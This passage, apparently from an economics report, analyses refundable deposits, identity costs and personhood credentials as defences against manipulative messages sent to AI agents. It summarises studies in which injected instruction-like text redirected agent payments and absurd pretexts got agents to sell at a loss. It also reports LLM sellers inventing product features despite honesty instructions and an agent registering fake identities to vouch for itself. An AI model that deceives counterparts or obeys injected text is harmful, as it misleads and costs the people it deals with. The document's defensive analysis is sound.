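Lengthening the holding period from one month to three reduces the manipulator's limit from 3.8 times the caterer's to 2.8 times. Beyond three months, few more victims come forward, and the caterer's limit falls faster than the manipulator's. No holding period in the table stops the manipulator without also stopping the caterer. A caterer who writes to forty offices a month at $8.33 each would also have about $1,000 held in deposits at any time.

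Some deceptions take longer than any reasonable holding period. *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)* (Neely, 2026) recounts how attackers posing as recruiters took a software engineer through months of interviews for a fictitious company. They got the engineer to install a malicious coding assignment on a work computer, which led to the theft of $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The attackers would have got back any deposit on their first message long before the theft, and with that much to gain they could have afforded to lose it.

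### Counting complaints together

A platform might do better by treating similar messages as a group. Suppose a manipulator sends the same message to 20 offices, and the platform takes all 20 deposits if at least three recipients complain successfully in time. If each recipient has an independent 16% chance of doing so, the manipulator loses all 20 deposits 64% of the time. An honest caterer who sends 20 messages and loses 3% of individual rulings would lose all the deposits only about 2% of the time. Ignoring the holding cost, a deposit of $12.50 per message would stop the manipulator, and the caterer would be willing to post up to about $24 per message.

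Victims who never notice would benefit from the complaints of those who do. But this works only if the platform can tell which messages belong together, and a language model can write each one differently. A rival could also set up three fake offices and make the caterer lose all 20 deposits through false complaints.

### Larger penalties for harm that is harder to catch

The sender's rule resembles the economist Gary Becker's 1968 argument about crime. Becker argued that people weigh the gain from an offence against the probability and size of the punishment, so heavier punishment can make up for a lower chance of catching offenders. Because catching offenders is expensive, the cheapest policy may be to catch a few and fine them heavily.

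Raising the penalty to make up for rare detection works less well for deposits than for fines, because everyone has to put up the money in advance. A court can fine the few people it convicts $800 without collecting anything from the rest. If only one harmful message in 100 led to a forfeiture, a deposit scheme would have to collect $800 from every stranger to deter a manipulator who gains $8 per message.

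The deposit is also the most that the adjudicator can take. Someone who paid a false invoice for $50,000 can claim the $50 deposit, but has to find the sender and go to court for the rest. Tech Policy Press concludes that under current US law, probably nobody is liable if an agent transfers $500 in cryptocurrency after following instructions in a malicious message.

Reputation can also make penalties heavier where detection is weak. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated marketplaces where language models write product listings. The platform can't check the sellers' claims and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. It ignores a low rate of complaints, much as Bonded Sender did, and lowers a seller's rating for complaints above that rate.

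Buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. Yang and colleagues therefore increase the penalty with the seller's rating. With the settings they derive, the penalty for excess complaints is about 4.6 times as large for a top-rated seller as for one with the lowest rating. Under a similar rule for deposits, familiar senders would risk more on an important claim, whereas the attention bond exempts them.

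The experiments also cast doubt on whether agents respond to penalties as the sender's rule assumes. Under competitive pressure, models invented product features in 63–80% of listings despite an instruction to be honest. They did this much less once lying lost them sales, but only when a short note, shown after their rating fell, prompted them to reconsider what they were doing. An agent that loses deposits may likewise fail to connect the loss with what it wrote unless its developer makes that connection explicit.

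### Deposits as false signs of trust

A deposit could even help a manipulator by making a message look trustworthy. The usual argument is that people won't stake money they expect to lose, so a stake is evidence of quality. Van Alstyne, who worked on the attention bond, has since extended this idea to truth. AEI, an American think tank, describes a proposal in which speakers would put money in escrow to back their claims.

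Some evidence suggests that this works. *Truth warrants* reports three large studies in which social media users could accept financial responsibility for the accuracy of what they shared. Having this option improved the quality of the news they shared and led people to think the news was more accurate.

That extra confidence is dangerous if liars seldom lose their deposits. Suppose the manipulator who gains $8 per message adds a $10 deposit and loses it 16% of the time, at an average cost of $1.60. If the deposit persuades 25% more people, the average gain before that cost rises to $10, and the manipulator ends up 40 cents better off per message than with no deposit. If the deposit also makes victims less suspicious, so that only 30% of them ever notice instead of 50%, its average cost falls to 96 cents. The manipulator then recovers that cost if the deposit persuades 12% more people.

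The same $10 deposit costs the caterer 30 cents on average, so honest senders pay less, as the signalling argument requires. But the manipulator can more easily afford to look honest, because $1.60 is 20% of what it gains from a message, while 30 cents is 60% of what the caterer gains.

In the experiment on email stamps that Loder and colleagues cite, recipients didn't treat postage as a sign of quality, so a plain payment for attention may be less misleading than a guarantee of truth. A platform could also hide the deposit from the person or agent who judges the message. *Misinformation and Mistrust*, a study of fake reviews on Amazon, examines how they can mislead buyers about particular products and make people distrust ratings in general. Similarly, if swindlers regularly posted deposits and got them back, honest senders might be paying for a signal that nobody believed.

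When a deposit buys a place in the queue, it can help a manipulator without persuading anyone. In one test by Sreedhar and colleagues, attackers who posted twice the required deposit kept agents from reading any genuine requests.

### Experiments on agents as targets

Being first matters a great deal to some agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents represent restaurants or building contractors. An assistant searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals and pays for the one it chooses. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. An order that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order is worth nothing.

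Every model tested chose the first proposal it received 60–100% of the time. Responding first gave a business 10 to 30 times the chance of a sale. If agents treat paid messages the same way, a manipulator who pays to be read first may gain a much better chance of being chosen, as well as the agent's attention.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether businesses could manipulate assistants through their published descriptions. Some descriptions claimed fake awards, invented thousands of satisfied customers or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others contained text written to look like instructions to the assistant, in a milder and a stronger version. An honest description served as the control.

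| Assistant's model | Ordinary persuasion | Text posing as instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Increased payments to the manipulator | Often redirected all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Increased payments, especially with fake awards and popularity | Often redirected all payments |

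Nobody posted deposits in this market, but the differences between models matter for deposits. An agent that recognizes a fake award can claim the deposit immediately, so agents that resist manipulation could protect the others.

Suppose a manipulator gains $50 from each agent that believes a message, and one agent in five does, so the average gain is $10 per message. Believers claim the deposits on 16% of the messages they receive, as before. If the other agents claim 90% of theirs, the overall forfeiture rate is about 75%, and a deposit of $13.30 is enough to stop the manipulator. The deposit has to be more than $312 if the other agents delete the message instead, or if the manipulator can find out which agents are gullible and write only to them.

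Resistance to familiar tricks may not extend to strange ones. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) used 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 negotiating tactics, many absurd. They tested these in a market where one seller had ten coffee beans and there was one buyer. The seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer at $8, so any price in between benefited both.

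When GPT-5 negotiated with itself 1,000 times without these tactics, every deal fell in that range. When buyers used them, they sometimes got the seller to accept a loss. Sellers accepted low prices because buyers cited an invented treaty on coffee or claimed that their payment software couldn't go above $2. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training mainly covers tricks that work on people. An agent that accepts such a pretext is unlikely to report it, and a similar model acting as adjudicator might accept it too.

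Huang and colleagues also summarise an earlier test in which single malicious messages spread through more than 100 agents and circulated for over twelve minutes. If each agent forwarded the message to contacts who didn't require a deposit from that agent, the attacker would have to post only one deposit. If forwarding always required a deposit, most of the money at risk would belong to the victims.

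### Bonds against deceptive negotiation

In crypto.news' *Every AI agent will need a passport* (2026), Tanisha Katara, who runs a blockchain consulting firm, proposes a bond aimed directly at manipulation. An agent would post it before a high-value negotiation, and the recipient would set the amount. The agent would get the money back if the negotiation went well, but would lose some or all of it for using deceptive tactics. Katara thinks a verified identity and a public record would be enough for smaller matters, such as booking a haircut.

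Katara's own example shows how hard it would be to define deception. A hair salon's agent starts with a high price, pretends that few appointments are left and pushes extras that the customer didn't ask about. Only the claim about appointments is clearly false. The high opening price and the extras are ordinary bargaining, though the extras may be annoying.

US law makes a similar distinction. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, but liability ordinarily requires a material representation, omission or promise. The invented coffee treaty would probably qualify as a false representation. A buyer who calls the beans hostages and offers a ransom hasn't claimed anything that a seller should take literally, even if the tactic persuades an agent to sell for too little. Zhang and colleagues note that anchoring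 and framing may also work on language-model agents, and neither requires a false statement.

A rule based on intent would be even harder to apply. *We're more willing to use deceptive tactics* (Young, 2020) reports research showing that people accept more deception when a bot negotiates for them. But the merchant agents in Yang and colleagues' study invented product features even when told to be honest, so a false claim doesn't prove that the owner wanted to deceive. It would be simpler to ask whether the claim was false and whether it mattered to the deal.

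Katara suggests that software could automatically punish clear violations, such as no-shows, provably false prices and broken commitments, because both sides record the conversation. That record can prove what price the salon quoted, but not whether the customer turned up or, without the salon's calendar, how many appointments were free.

### Claims that someone can check

These bonds work best when a message makes a specific promise that the recipient can soon compare with what happened. Suppose a caterer hides an $8 service charge until the invoice arrives. If 95% of customers notice, 98% of those do so before the bond is returned, and the adjudicator upholds 90% of their complaints, the caterer forfeits the bond about 84% of the time. A $9.55 bond would then remove the profit from hiding the charge, and an honest caterer would still be willing to post it.

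Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested a bond of this kind with GPT-4o agents as buyers and sellers. A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a poor one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller who passed off a poor product as good made $6, compared with $4 for selling a good one. Buyers learned the true quality after the purchase.

In one version of the market, sellers had only their ratings to protect, while in the other they could also stake $8 on a claim of good quality. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and would receive the $8 if the claim was false. A seller who lied and lost the stake lost $2 overall. If buyers challenged a share p of false claims, lying earned 6 − 8p dollars on average, so honesty was more profitable when p was above one quarter.

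| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Poor products sold as good | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The share of sales that were deceptive fell from about 13% to 3%. This is a large improvement, though each version was run only five times and the number of deceptive sales varied widely between runs. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) also found that staked claims limited deception in an experiment with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales.

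The simulation made the adjudicator's job easy because every buyer discovered the truth, the stake was still available, and challenges to false claims always succeeded. At the 16% forfeiture rate from the earlier example, lying would have earned more than honesty, at $4.72 on average. The stake would have had to exceed $12.50, instead of $8, to deter lying. Sellers could also stake nothing, so buyers had to be wary of claims without a stake.

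The number of deceptive sales also varied with the pressure on sellers. In further runs, Lei and colleagues let sellers exchange messages and told them about financial troubles. With stakes, there were no deceptive sales when sellers faced higher platform fees, an average of one per run when they faced debt, and 8.0 during a price war. Without stakes, the price war average was 9.8, which is hardly any difference given how much the runs varied.

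Some services can be checked by doing the work again. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for trust between agents, includes an option for validators to do this after putting up a stake of their own. This would work better for calculations than for services that are hard to repeat, such as providing lunch.

A bond on delivery also has to cover any money that the customer pays in advance. If a swindler takes $200 for a lunch that never arrives and loses the bond 84% of the time, the bond has to be more than $238 to remove the profit. Holding the $200 until the food arrives would be simpler, since the swindler would then have nothing to gain by not delivering.

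## Rich and poor senders, free allowances and cheap identities

The sender's rule compares the dollars a message may earn with the dollars a deposit may cost. But a dollar matters much more to some senders than to others, and some have no money to spare. A $238 bond on a catering order is routine for a large firm, but a cook who has just started a business may not be able to afford it.

### How much a dollar matters

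Condorelli (2013), in *Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources*, gives a simple formula for what people will pay. If something is worth v to someone, and parting with money costs them an extra m per dollar, perhaps because they can borrow only at high interest, the most they will pay is

v/(1 + m)

A charge sorts senders by this ratio, not by v. Suppose a student writes to a professor about a scholarship, and a company invites the same professor to a sales webinar. On a common scale, the student's message is worth 30 and the company's is worth 2. If m is 59 for the student and zero for the company, the student will pay at most 50 cents and the company at most $2. A charge of $1 would therefore block the student's message but not the company's.

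A deposit can reverse this order, because the professor can refund one sender and not the other after reading their messages. If the student loses the deposit 3% of the time and the company 60%, and holding costs are negligible, the student should be willing to risk up to $16.70 and the company only $3.33. Refunds therefore protect poor senders much better than postage does, but only if those senders can raise the money for the deposit.

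Levine thought a bond of a couple of dollars might mean little to an American but would take a large part of a week's disposable income from someone at a cybercafe in Ghana or Nepal, or from a student in Iraq with whom he was corresponding. They probably couldn't have bought the bond anyway, since they had no bank account. He expected bonds to end email from the poorest countries and from those whose currencies people can't freely exchange. Campaigners against Goodmail had a similar worry about small charities.

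Agents can now pay from cryptocurrency wallets, which don't require a bank account, but somebody still has to put money in the wallet.

### Having the money at all

A deposit can cost a sender very little and still require a lot of cash. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 messages a day with a $1 deposit on each, and recipients return the deposits after seven days. The agent's owner always has $7,000 tied up. At 10% interest a year, that costs $700 a year, or about 0.2 cents per message. A business with $7,000 in the bank would hardly notice, but a sender without it can't send that many messages, even if recipients want them.

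Borrowing is of limited help. A lender who charges 120% a year would raise the holding cost to 2.3 cents per message, more than four times what the choir earns from each one. The lender also has to worry that the borrower may forfeit the deposits, and a newcomer has no record to reassure them.

Quick refunds help more. If recipients ruled on each message within an hour, the same 1,000 messages a day would tie up about $42. A sender with $70 could send 1,680 messages a day instead of ten. So a platform that wants to include poor senders may do better to speed up rulings than to lower the deposit, especially if a lower deposit would let in junk.

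In the summer of 2026, an AI agent had too little money to compete for a paid task. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026) published an email from the agent, whose operator had given it a server, a wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. It found a market where agents compete for paid tasks, which it called "open at the identity layer, closed at the capital layer." By its own account, the market accepted a wallet key it had created thirty seconds earlier, with no identity check. But the only task that would pay quickly enough required a stake of $13.27 to compete for $10.50.

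Richer senders can also buy agents that lose fewer deposits. Suppose a cheap agent chooses recipients badly and forfeits 12% of its deposits, while an expensive one forfeits 3%. With a $1 deposit, the cheap agent's owner loses an average of 12 cents per message and the expensive agent's owner loses 3 cents, even if what they offer is equally good.

### When a price chooses badly

Economists have studied similar problems in allocating vaccines, housing and school places. Condorelli considers an authority with a few identical objects to distribute. It wants them to go to people with a trait it can't see, and it can learn only what each person would pay and a few public facts about them. A price works well if people who would pay more are also more likely to have the trait, even when the authority's aim has nothing to do with money.

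The price fails if the people who would pay most tend to be the wrong recipients. In Condorelli's example, rich people would pay more for a flu vaccine but may meet fewer people at work, so vaccinating them prevents fewer infections. The authority distributing the vaccine would like to favour those who offer least, but then everyone would make a low offer. The best it can do is ignore money, choose by what it can observe and draw lots among people it cannot tell apart. A professor looking for promising students is in much the same position if students' ability to pay is unrelated to their promise.

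Whether people should be allowed to resell what they receive depends on why they were given it. The authority in Condorelli's model has to ban resale, because otherwise the objects it hands out would end up with whoever pays most. But he also describes work by Che and colleagues on people who value something highly and can't raise the cash, where lotteries can also beat a market and resale always helps. A free allowance of messages could therefore be transferable if it is meant to make up for a shortage of cash, but should not be if it is meant to favour poor senders.

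Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021), in *Redistribution Through Markets*, study a planner who cares how much a dollar matters to each person but can't observe it. *Inequality and Market Design* (Dworczak, 2024) works through a simple version. What people would pay runs evenly from 0 to 1, and the planner shares the revenue equally among everyone. Let λ(r) be the social value of giving a dollar to people who would pay r, on a scale where the average for everyone is 1. The value of serving one more person who would pay r is

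V(r) = (2r − 1) + ∫ᵣ¹ λ(x) dx

The term in brackets is the extra revenue, which is less than r because the planner has to lower the price for everyone who would pay more. The integral is what those people gain from the lower price. As r rises, the term in brackets grows at a rate of 2 and the integral shrinks at a rate of λ(r). Serving the highest payers first is therefore best if λ(r) never exceeds 2, meaning that people who would pay any given amount are, on average, no more than twice as needy as the average person.

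If λ(r) exceeds 2 for some r, the planner may do better by adding a cheaper option that offers only a chance of service. For example, a professor could read every message that comes with $5 and a random half of those that come with $1. Senders with plenty of money would mostly pay the $5. But this wastes some of the professor's attention on less valuable messages, and it works only if senders make low offers because they are poor. If most low offers come from senders who don't much care whether anyone reads their messages, a single price is better.

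The case for rationing buyers is weaker in the 2018 working version of *Redistribution through Markets*. Under certain technical conditions, rationing buyers is never best if the planner can pay everyone a fixed sum, because the poorest people don't buy at all and only a payment can reach them. According to the same paper, however, a fixed payment for taking part attracts people who come only for the money. If a message platform gave each new account a dollar for deposits, one owner could open a thousand accounts.

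*Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023) gives two conditions for offering something free to the people in a group who would pay least for it. A dollar must do more good in that group than in the planner's budget, which implies that the planner can't easily pay the group directly. Everyone in the group must also want the thing at least a little. The paper suggests that prices suit corporations, since the revenue can usually do more good elsewhere.

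This supports free messages for individuals and deposits for companies, although many people never write to strangers and so have no use for free messages unless they can sell them. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025) explains that governments can help the poor through an income tax by itself if people differ only in earning power and their preferences meet a technical condition, but a messaging platform can't tax its users' incomes.

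### Free messages and extra identities

Suppose every account can send 20 free messages a day to strangers. A student who stays within that limit never needs a deposit, but someone who opens 50,000 accounts can send a million messages a day without putting down a deposit either. This tactic, called identity splitting, undermines any rule that treats each account as a separate sender.

A charge for opening an account limits the damage if the platform closes bad accounts quickly. If an account costs one cent and lasts a day, each free message costs 0.05 cents, far less than the 0.95 cents per message that a plausible scam earned in the earlier example. At $5 per account, each message costs 25 cents, which would stop the scam. But a student who writes to ten strangers a year would pay 50 cents per message in the first year, so the allowance would no longer be free for the people it was meant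 to help.

Deposits that rise with volume have the same weakness. Suppose the first message of the day needs a one-cent deposit, the next one two cents, and so on. Someone who wants to send 100 messages can avoid most of the increase:

| Accounts | Messages from each | Total deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $50.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5.50 |
| 100 | 1 | $1.00 |

An honest business that sends everything under its own name would post the full $50.50 deposit. Laurie and Clayton's records show that some honest people send much more email than others, so many legitimate senders would also have to post full deposits.

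Signatures don't stop one attacker from creating many identities. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proves that its identity system prevents an attacker from posing as a registered agent, but it relies on the cost of registration to limit how many valid identities one attacker can create. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) gives each new agent only a little influence over a shared knowledge base. It acknowledges that enough new agents could still outweigh established ones, because creating an agent costs almost nothing.

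The agent that wrote to Schneier described how easily it had obtained an email identity. It ran its own mail server and used sslip.io, a free service that turns any internet address into a domain name. Email's rules accept such a name as a valid destination, so the agent didn't need to buy a domain or supply a card or phone number. Other servers accepted six of its first seven outgoing messages. The seventh failed because the agent's internet address had no name registered to it, and only the owner of that block of addresses could register one.

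The agent reported that no identity check had stopped it in 20 hours. The obstacles it described were puzzles meant for humans, websites that refused connections from data centres, payments that took days to clear and rules about the age of accounts. Another agent told Schneier that it had to send its email through an outside provider because most mail services wouldn't accept messages from its own server. So a name is easy to get, but it's harder to get an internet address that other servers trust.

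The first agent also complained that websites refused it even when it disclosed that it was an AI, just as they would have refused a program that hid this. A refundable deposit could have given the agent another way in, though its $4.75 would have covered only two $2 deposits at a time.

### Why newcomers pay dues

If bad senders can always return under a new name, it makes sense to distrust every new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculate the loss this distrust causes. In their model, players meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheaters get nothing. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2, while the cooperator loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players.

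If nobody can change names, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and almost everyone cooperates. If new names are free, a cheat can come back as a newcomer. Honest behaviour then survives if established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it. These dues make a good name worth keeping. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α)

which is a loss of about 5% if a tenth of the players leave each round and 14% if a quarter do. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes or act out of malice. Since owners can create and discard agents within hours, turnover may be high among agents, and the dues would then cost more.

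Real dues take many forms. Friedman and Resnick mention that new eBay sellers have to accept lower prices. The agent that wrote to Schneier had its post deleted from one online forum because its account was less than seven days old. Waiting is a weak form of dues for agents, though, because an operator can open 50,000 accounts today and use them all next week.

Money is a more efficient form of dues, because somebody else receives what the newcomer pays. But Friedman and Resnick show that differences in wealth undermine this solution. In their example, players stay for ten rounds on average, and money matters a hundred times as much to the poor as to the wealthy. A wealthy player gains 1 by cheating once, so the fee for a new name has to be worth more than 1 to the wealthy, and therefore more than 100 to the poor. A poor player gains only about 10 from the whole game, so any fee that deters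 wealthy cheats keeps out every poor player.

With a bond on each name, honest players would get their money back. Friedman and Resnick mention this option in a footnote but prefer fees, because a fee doesn't require an authority to decide who misbehaved. Poor players would also still have to pay upfront for a bond large enough to deter wealthy ones.

### Waivers, vouching and effort

A recipient can exempt some strangers from the deposit. The professor could waive it for anyone whose university confirms that they are a student. Opening more accounts wouldn't help a sender get more waivers, because new accounts don't come with a university's confirmation. But an applicant outside any university would still have to pay the deposit. Loder and colleagues point out that if only senders on a permitted list can get through, strangers have to ask for permission outside the medium, often at higher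 cost. For the student in Iraq, a phone call to the professor might cost more than the deposit.

Someone with money can also cover deposits for someone without it. If a university put up $1,000, its students could have 500 two-dollar deposits outstanding at once. The university would lose money on students who sent junk, so it would have a reason to stop them. A charity could do the same for people who don't belong to a university.

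Vouching without money is easier to abuse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers many identities, which then recommend one another until the agent looks like a popular, well-reviewed business. *Deliberative Curation* uses EigenTrust, which starts from a few agents that people already trust and counts only recommendations that lead back to them. This stops fake identities from benefiting by recommending only each other, but it also leaves honest newcomers without any recommendations that count if no trusted agent knows them.

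Effort is the remaining substitute for money. Akbarpour and colleagues cite an old argument that making people go to some trouble for a benefit can screen out the rich, as long as the trouble is less of a burden on the poor. Computation doesn't meet this condition, because anyone with money can buy more of it. A task that takes human time might meet it. Ten seconds is worth about 11 cents to someone who earns $40 an hour and only 0.6 cents to someone who earns $2, but a spammer can hire the lower-paid person to do the task.

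*Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) proposes repeated tasks with strict time limits, which restrict how many one person can complete. Someone who did nothing else for eight hours could complete 2,880 ten-second tasks. The scheme needs tasks that people can do quickly and AI systems can't. Puzzles meant for humans stopped Schneier's correspondent on several websites, but Adler, Hitzig and colleagues consider such puzzles inadequate against sophisticated AI (*Personhood credentials*, 2024).

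Effort is also wasted, whereas a payment at least benefits whoever receives it. Condorelli (2012), in *What money canʼt buy*, examines when that waste is worthwhile. If all the candidates look alike, making them compete through effort is best when they become less likely to give up the more effort they have put in, as happens when a few people want the prize far more than everyone else does. If they become more likely to give up, choosing at random is better. An effort test therefore makes more sense for an inbox where a few messages are extremely important to their senders than for one where most messages matter about equally.

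### One credential per person

Free allowances and rising deposits would work much better if nobody could have more than one account. Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to arrange this without revealing who owns which account:

1. A person creates a pair of cryptographic keys for a new pseudonym and disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number.
2. The person signs the disguised key with their real identity and sends it to an intermediary.
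3. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't already had a pseudonym certified, then signs the disguised key.
4. The person removes the random number, which leaves an ordinary public key with the intermediary's signature.

The intermediary knows who has a pseudonym but not which pseudonym is theirs. It could guess by matching a person's request to a new pseudonym that appears soon after, so people should wait a random time before using theirs.

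Adler and colleagues develop the same idea under the name personhood credentials. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, after a check that includes an offline step, such as appearing in person or showing a physical document. The holder can then prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing anything else. Each website sees a different pseudonym, and nobody can link a holder's pseudonyms, even if the websites and the issuer work together.

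With these credentials, sending a million free messages a day would take 50,000 people instead of 50,000 accounts. A platform could also withdraw the allowance from someone who abused it, and they couldn't get it back by opening a new account. The choir could still announce its concert to 1,000 people in a day by splitting the messages among its 50 members' allowances, which should be acceptable.

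A person can still get more than one allowance. Adler and colleagues favour several competing issuers so that no single organisation has too much power, but somebody who qualifies with three of them may get 60 free messages a day. Because websites can't connect a person's pseudonyms, a swindler who loses the allowance on one platform can start again on the next. Friedman and Resnick's system allows several communities to count as one, so that expulsion from any of them can lead to expulsion from all. That makes bans more effective but lets those communities connect more of what a person does.

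These credentials protect privacy much better than showing a passport to every website. The main risks come from the issuers and from websites that make the credential compulsory. Adler and colleagues warn about unequal access, the power of issuers and platforms, errors and attacks, and the risk that people may speak less freely because they doubt the promise of anonymity. Someone without identity documents might be unable to get a credential and also too poor to post a deposit.

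### One person with many agents

A credential can show that a person exists, but not how many agents that person runs. If each of 200 agents has its own allowance, their owner can send 4,000 free messages a day. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that proof of personhood doesn't carry over to agents, because they have no bodies to check and anyone can copy them at almost no cost. It suggests that staking money on each agent might be one way to make them count as separate, but this would favour owners who can afford many stakes.

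The more promising approach is to count owners. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends at most one root credential per person and a visible link from each agent to its owner, so that others can tell when several agents belong to the same person. One person's twenty agents would then share a single allowance of 20 messages a day, and their recommendations would count as one.

Limiting messages requires less disclosure than judging recommendations. With a rate-limiting nullifier, the cryptographic method that exposes members who exceed a quota, an owner's agents could share one quota without revealing that they belong together. But other agents can't discount recommendations from agents with the same owner unless they know which agents share that owner. An outsider might then connect the agent that books someone's medical appointments with the one that looks for a new job.

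Kgomo would require more disclosure than either. An agent that writes to a stranger would have to state whose authority it is using, what that authority permits and how to reach someone who can stop it. This would give the recipient of a harmful message somebody to complain to, but it would also end anonymous contact through agents, and some honest senders need anonymity.

### Renting out an identity

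All these limits depend on people keeping their credentials to themselves. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this point about World ID, which uses a biometric check to give each person one credential, and about anonymous tokens with a quota. Both systems' guarantees hold only if holders can't resell or share the credentials and agents can't generate them.

A free allowance of 20 messages a day is worth 12 cents a day to a junk sender who earns 0.6 cents per message, and $20 a day to a phisher who earns $1 per message. People for whom $2 is a large part of a week's spending money have the most reason to rent out their credentials. If the platform then withdraws the allowance, they lose it for good, but the phisher can rent someone else's.

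How much a phisher would pay for a credential depends on how often victims complain. If half of the messages lead to a successful complaint, and the platform acts at once, a credential lasts for two messages on average and earns the phisher about $2. If only one message in 1,000 leads to a successful complaint, the credential lasts for 1,000 messages on average and earns about $1,000.

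## Deposits in a simulated society of AI agents

Most of the evidence so far on deposits between AI agents comes from worked examples. In October 2026, Sreedhar and colleagues reported a direct test in which language models answered requests, and some messages carried a refundable deposit. The simulation supplied the messages and determined which ones carried a deposit, so no sender weighed the deposit against what it hoped to gain. The test therefore measures how well deposits help sort messages that have already arrived, but not whether they deter agents from sending them.

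### How the simulated inbox works

Each agent has an inbox and can read only a limited number of messages at each step. An agent that uses arrival order starts with the message that has waited longest, while one that uses "paid mail first" starts with messages that carry a deposit. As with an attention bond, the recipient sets the size of the deposit.

In the main test, one agent in a society of 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 needs to form a group of ten. Twenty-four agents share the relevant interest, but the interest is private, so the requester has to message agents and ask. An agent can join only if it reads the request before the request expires. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra in most runs, then generates the agent's reply based on that agent's private information.

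The sender gets the deposit back if the recipient reads and answers the message, and loses it otherwise. A refusal counts as an answer, so a junk sender may get its deposit back, unlike in the email schemes. The sender of a welcome message loses the deposit if the recipient never reads it.

### Finding a group

Sreedhar and colleagues deliberately set the volume of spam high enough that agents reading in arrival order never reached a relevant request. When agents read deposit-backed mail first, the requester found about 60% of the relevant agents in societies of every size, provided it had a topic directory or a perfect list of whom to ask.

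This large difference follows mostly from the set-up. Only genuine requests carried deposits, so a free label would have worked just as well if spammers had agreed not to use it. A supplementary test with heavy spam gives a more informative comparison. With a simulated filter that sorted messages into folders with 89% accuracy, and without deposits, requests reached about half of the relevant agents.

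If agents read every request that carried a deposit, the missing 40% must be mainly due to wrong answers by the model. Sixty percent of 24 is about 14 agents, more than the ten needed to form a group, yet groups formed in only about half of the societies. If each of the 24 had an independent 60% chance of saying yes, groups would form about 98% of the time. The difference is probably because agents with identical information shared one answer from the model, so a single mistake could remove many agents at once. A run with 16,000 agents made only 6 to 23 calls to the model. Real agents that all use the same model might also fail together, even if each made its own call.

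The number of agents made little difference because each agent received a similar amount of mail in every society. It mattered only when the requester had no directory and had to widen its search step by step. That search contacted at most 1,000 agents, a sixteenth of the largest society, and could tie up $50 with a five-cent deposit on each message.

A deposit also doesn't ensure that the recipient will remember the message. In a separate test, an agent with limited memory organised 20 meetings at once. When it forgot the oldest messages first, 97% of its proposals repeated times that someone had already rejected. Letting the model choose which conversations to keep reduced this to 58%, compared with about 11% when the agent had the whole history.

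### Deposits or the model's own choice

Sreedhar and colleagues also compared deposits with other ways of choosing what to read. An agent received 32 messages, one of them relevant, and could read 4, 8 or 16. This time, the relevant message and eight others carried deposits. The table shows how often the agent read the relevant message across 100 cases per setting, and how many tokens it used per decision.

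| How the agent chose | 4 reads | 8 reads | 16 reads | Tokens with 4 reads | Tokens with 16 reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 9% | 21% | 53% | 500 | 753 |
| Deposits first | 39% | 92% | 100% | 434 | 371 |
| Closest match to its published interests | 49% | 53% | 81% | 410 | 598 |
| Model chose from one line per message | 77% | 79% | 96% | 1,177 | 1,341 |

The results for deposits match what we would expect from the queue. Nine messages carried a deposit, so an agent with four reads had a four-in-nine (44%) chance of reaching the relevant one. With eight reads the chance was 89%, and with 16 it was certain. The deposits removed the 23 messages without one but did not separate the relevant message from the other eight.

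With 16 reads, agents that put deposits first answered correctly 98% of the time, compared with 93% for agents that received only the relevant message, but with 100 cases per setting, the difference could be chance. Agents that put deposits first used little more than a quarter of the tokens that agents used when the model chose which messages to read. With four reads, agents were much better at finding the relevant message when the model chose than when they put deposits first.

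However, letting the model choose which messages to read saved no tokens in this test. An agent that read all 32 messages used 740 tokens and was right 93% of the time, the same accuracy as an agent that let the model choose four. The messages averaged at most 23 tokens each, so reading one line of each first could save little. If each message had been 300 tokens long, reading all 32 would have taken 9,600 tokens, while reading a 20-token summary of each plus four full messages would have taken 1,840.

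Deposits also save little money. With 16 reads, putting deposits first used 970 fewer tokens than letting the model choose, which saves about one cent at $10 per million tokens. That is 0.11 cents for each of the nine deposits, so the saving disappears if posting and returning a deposit costs more than that.

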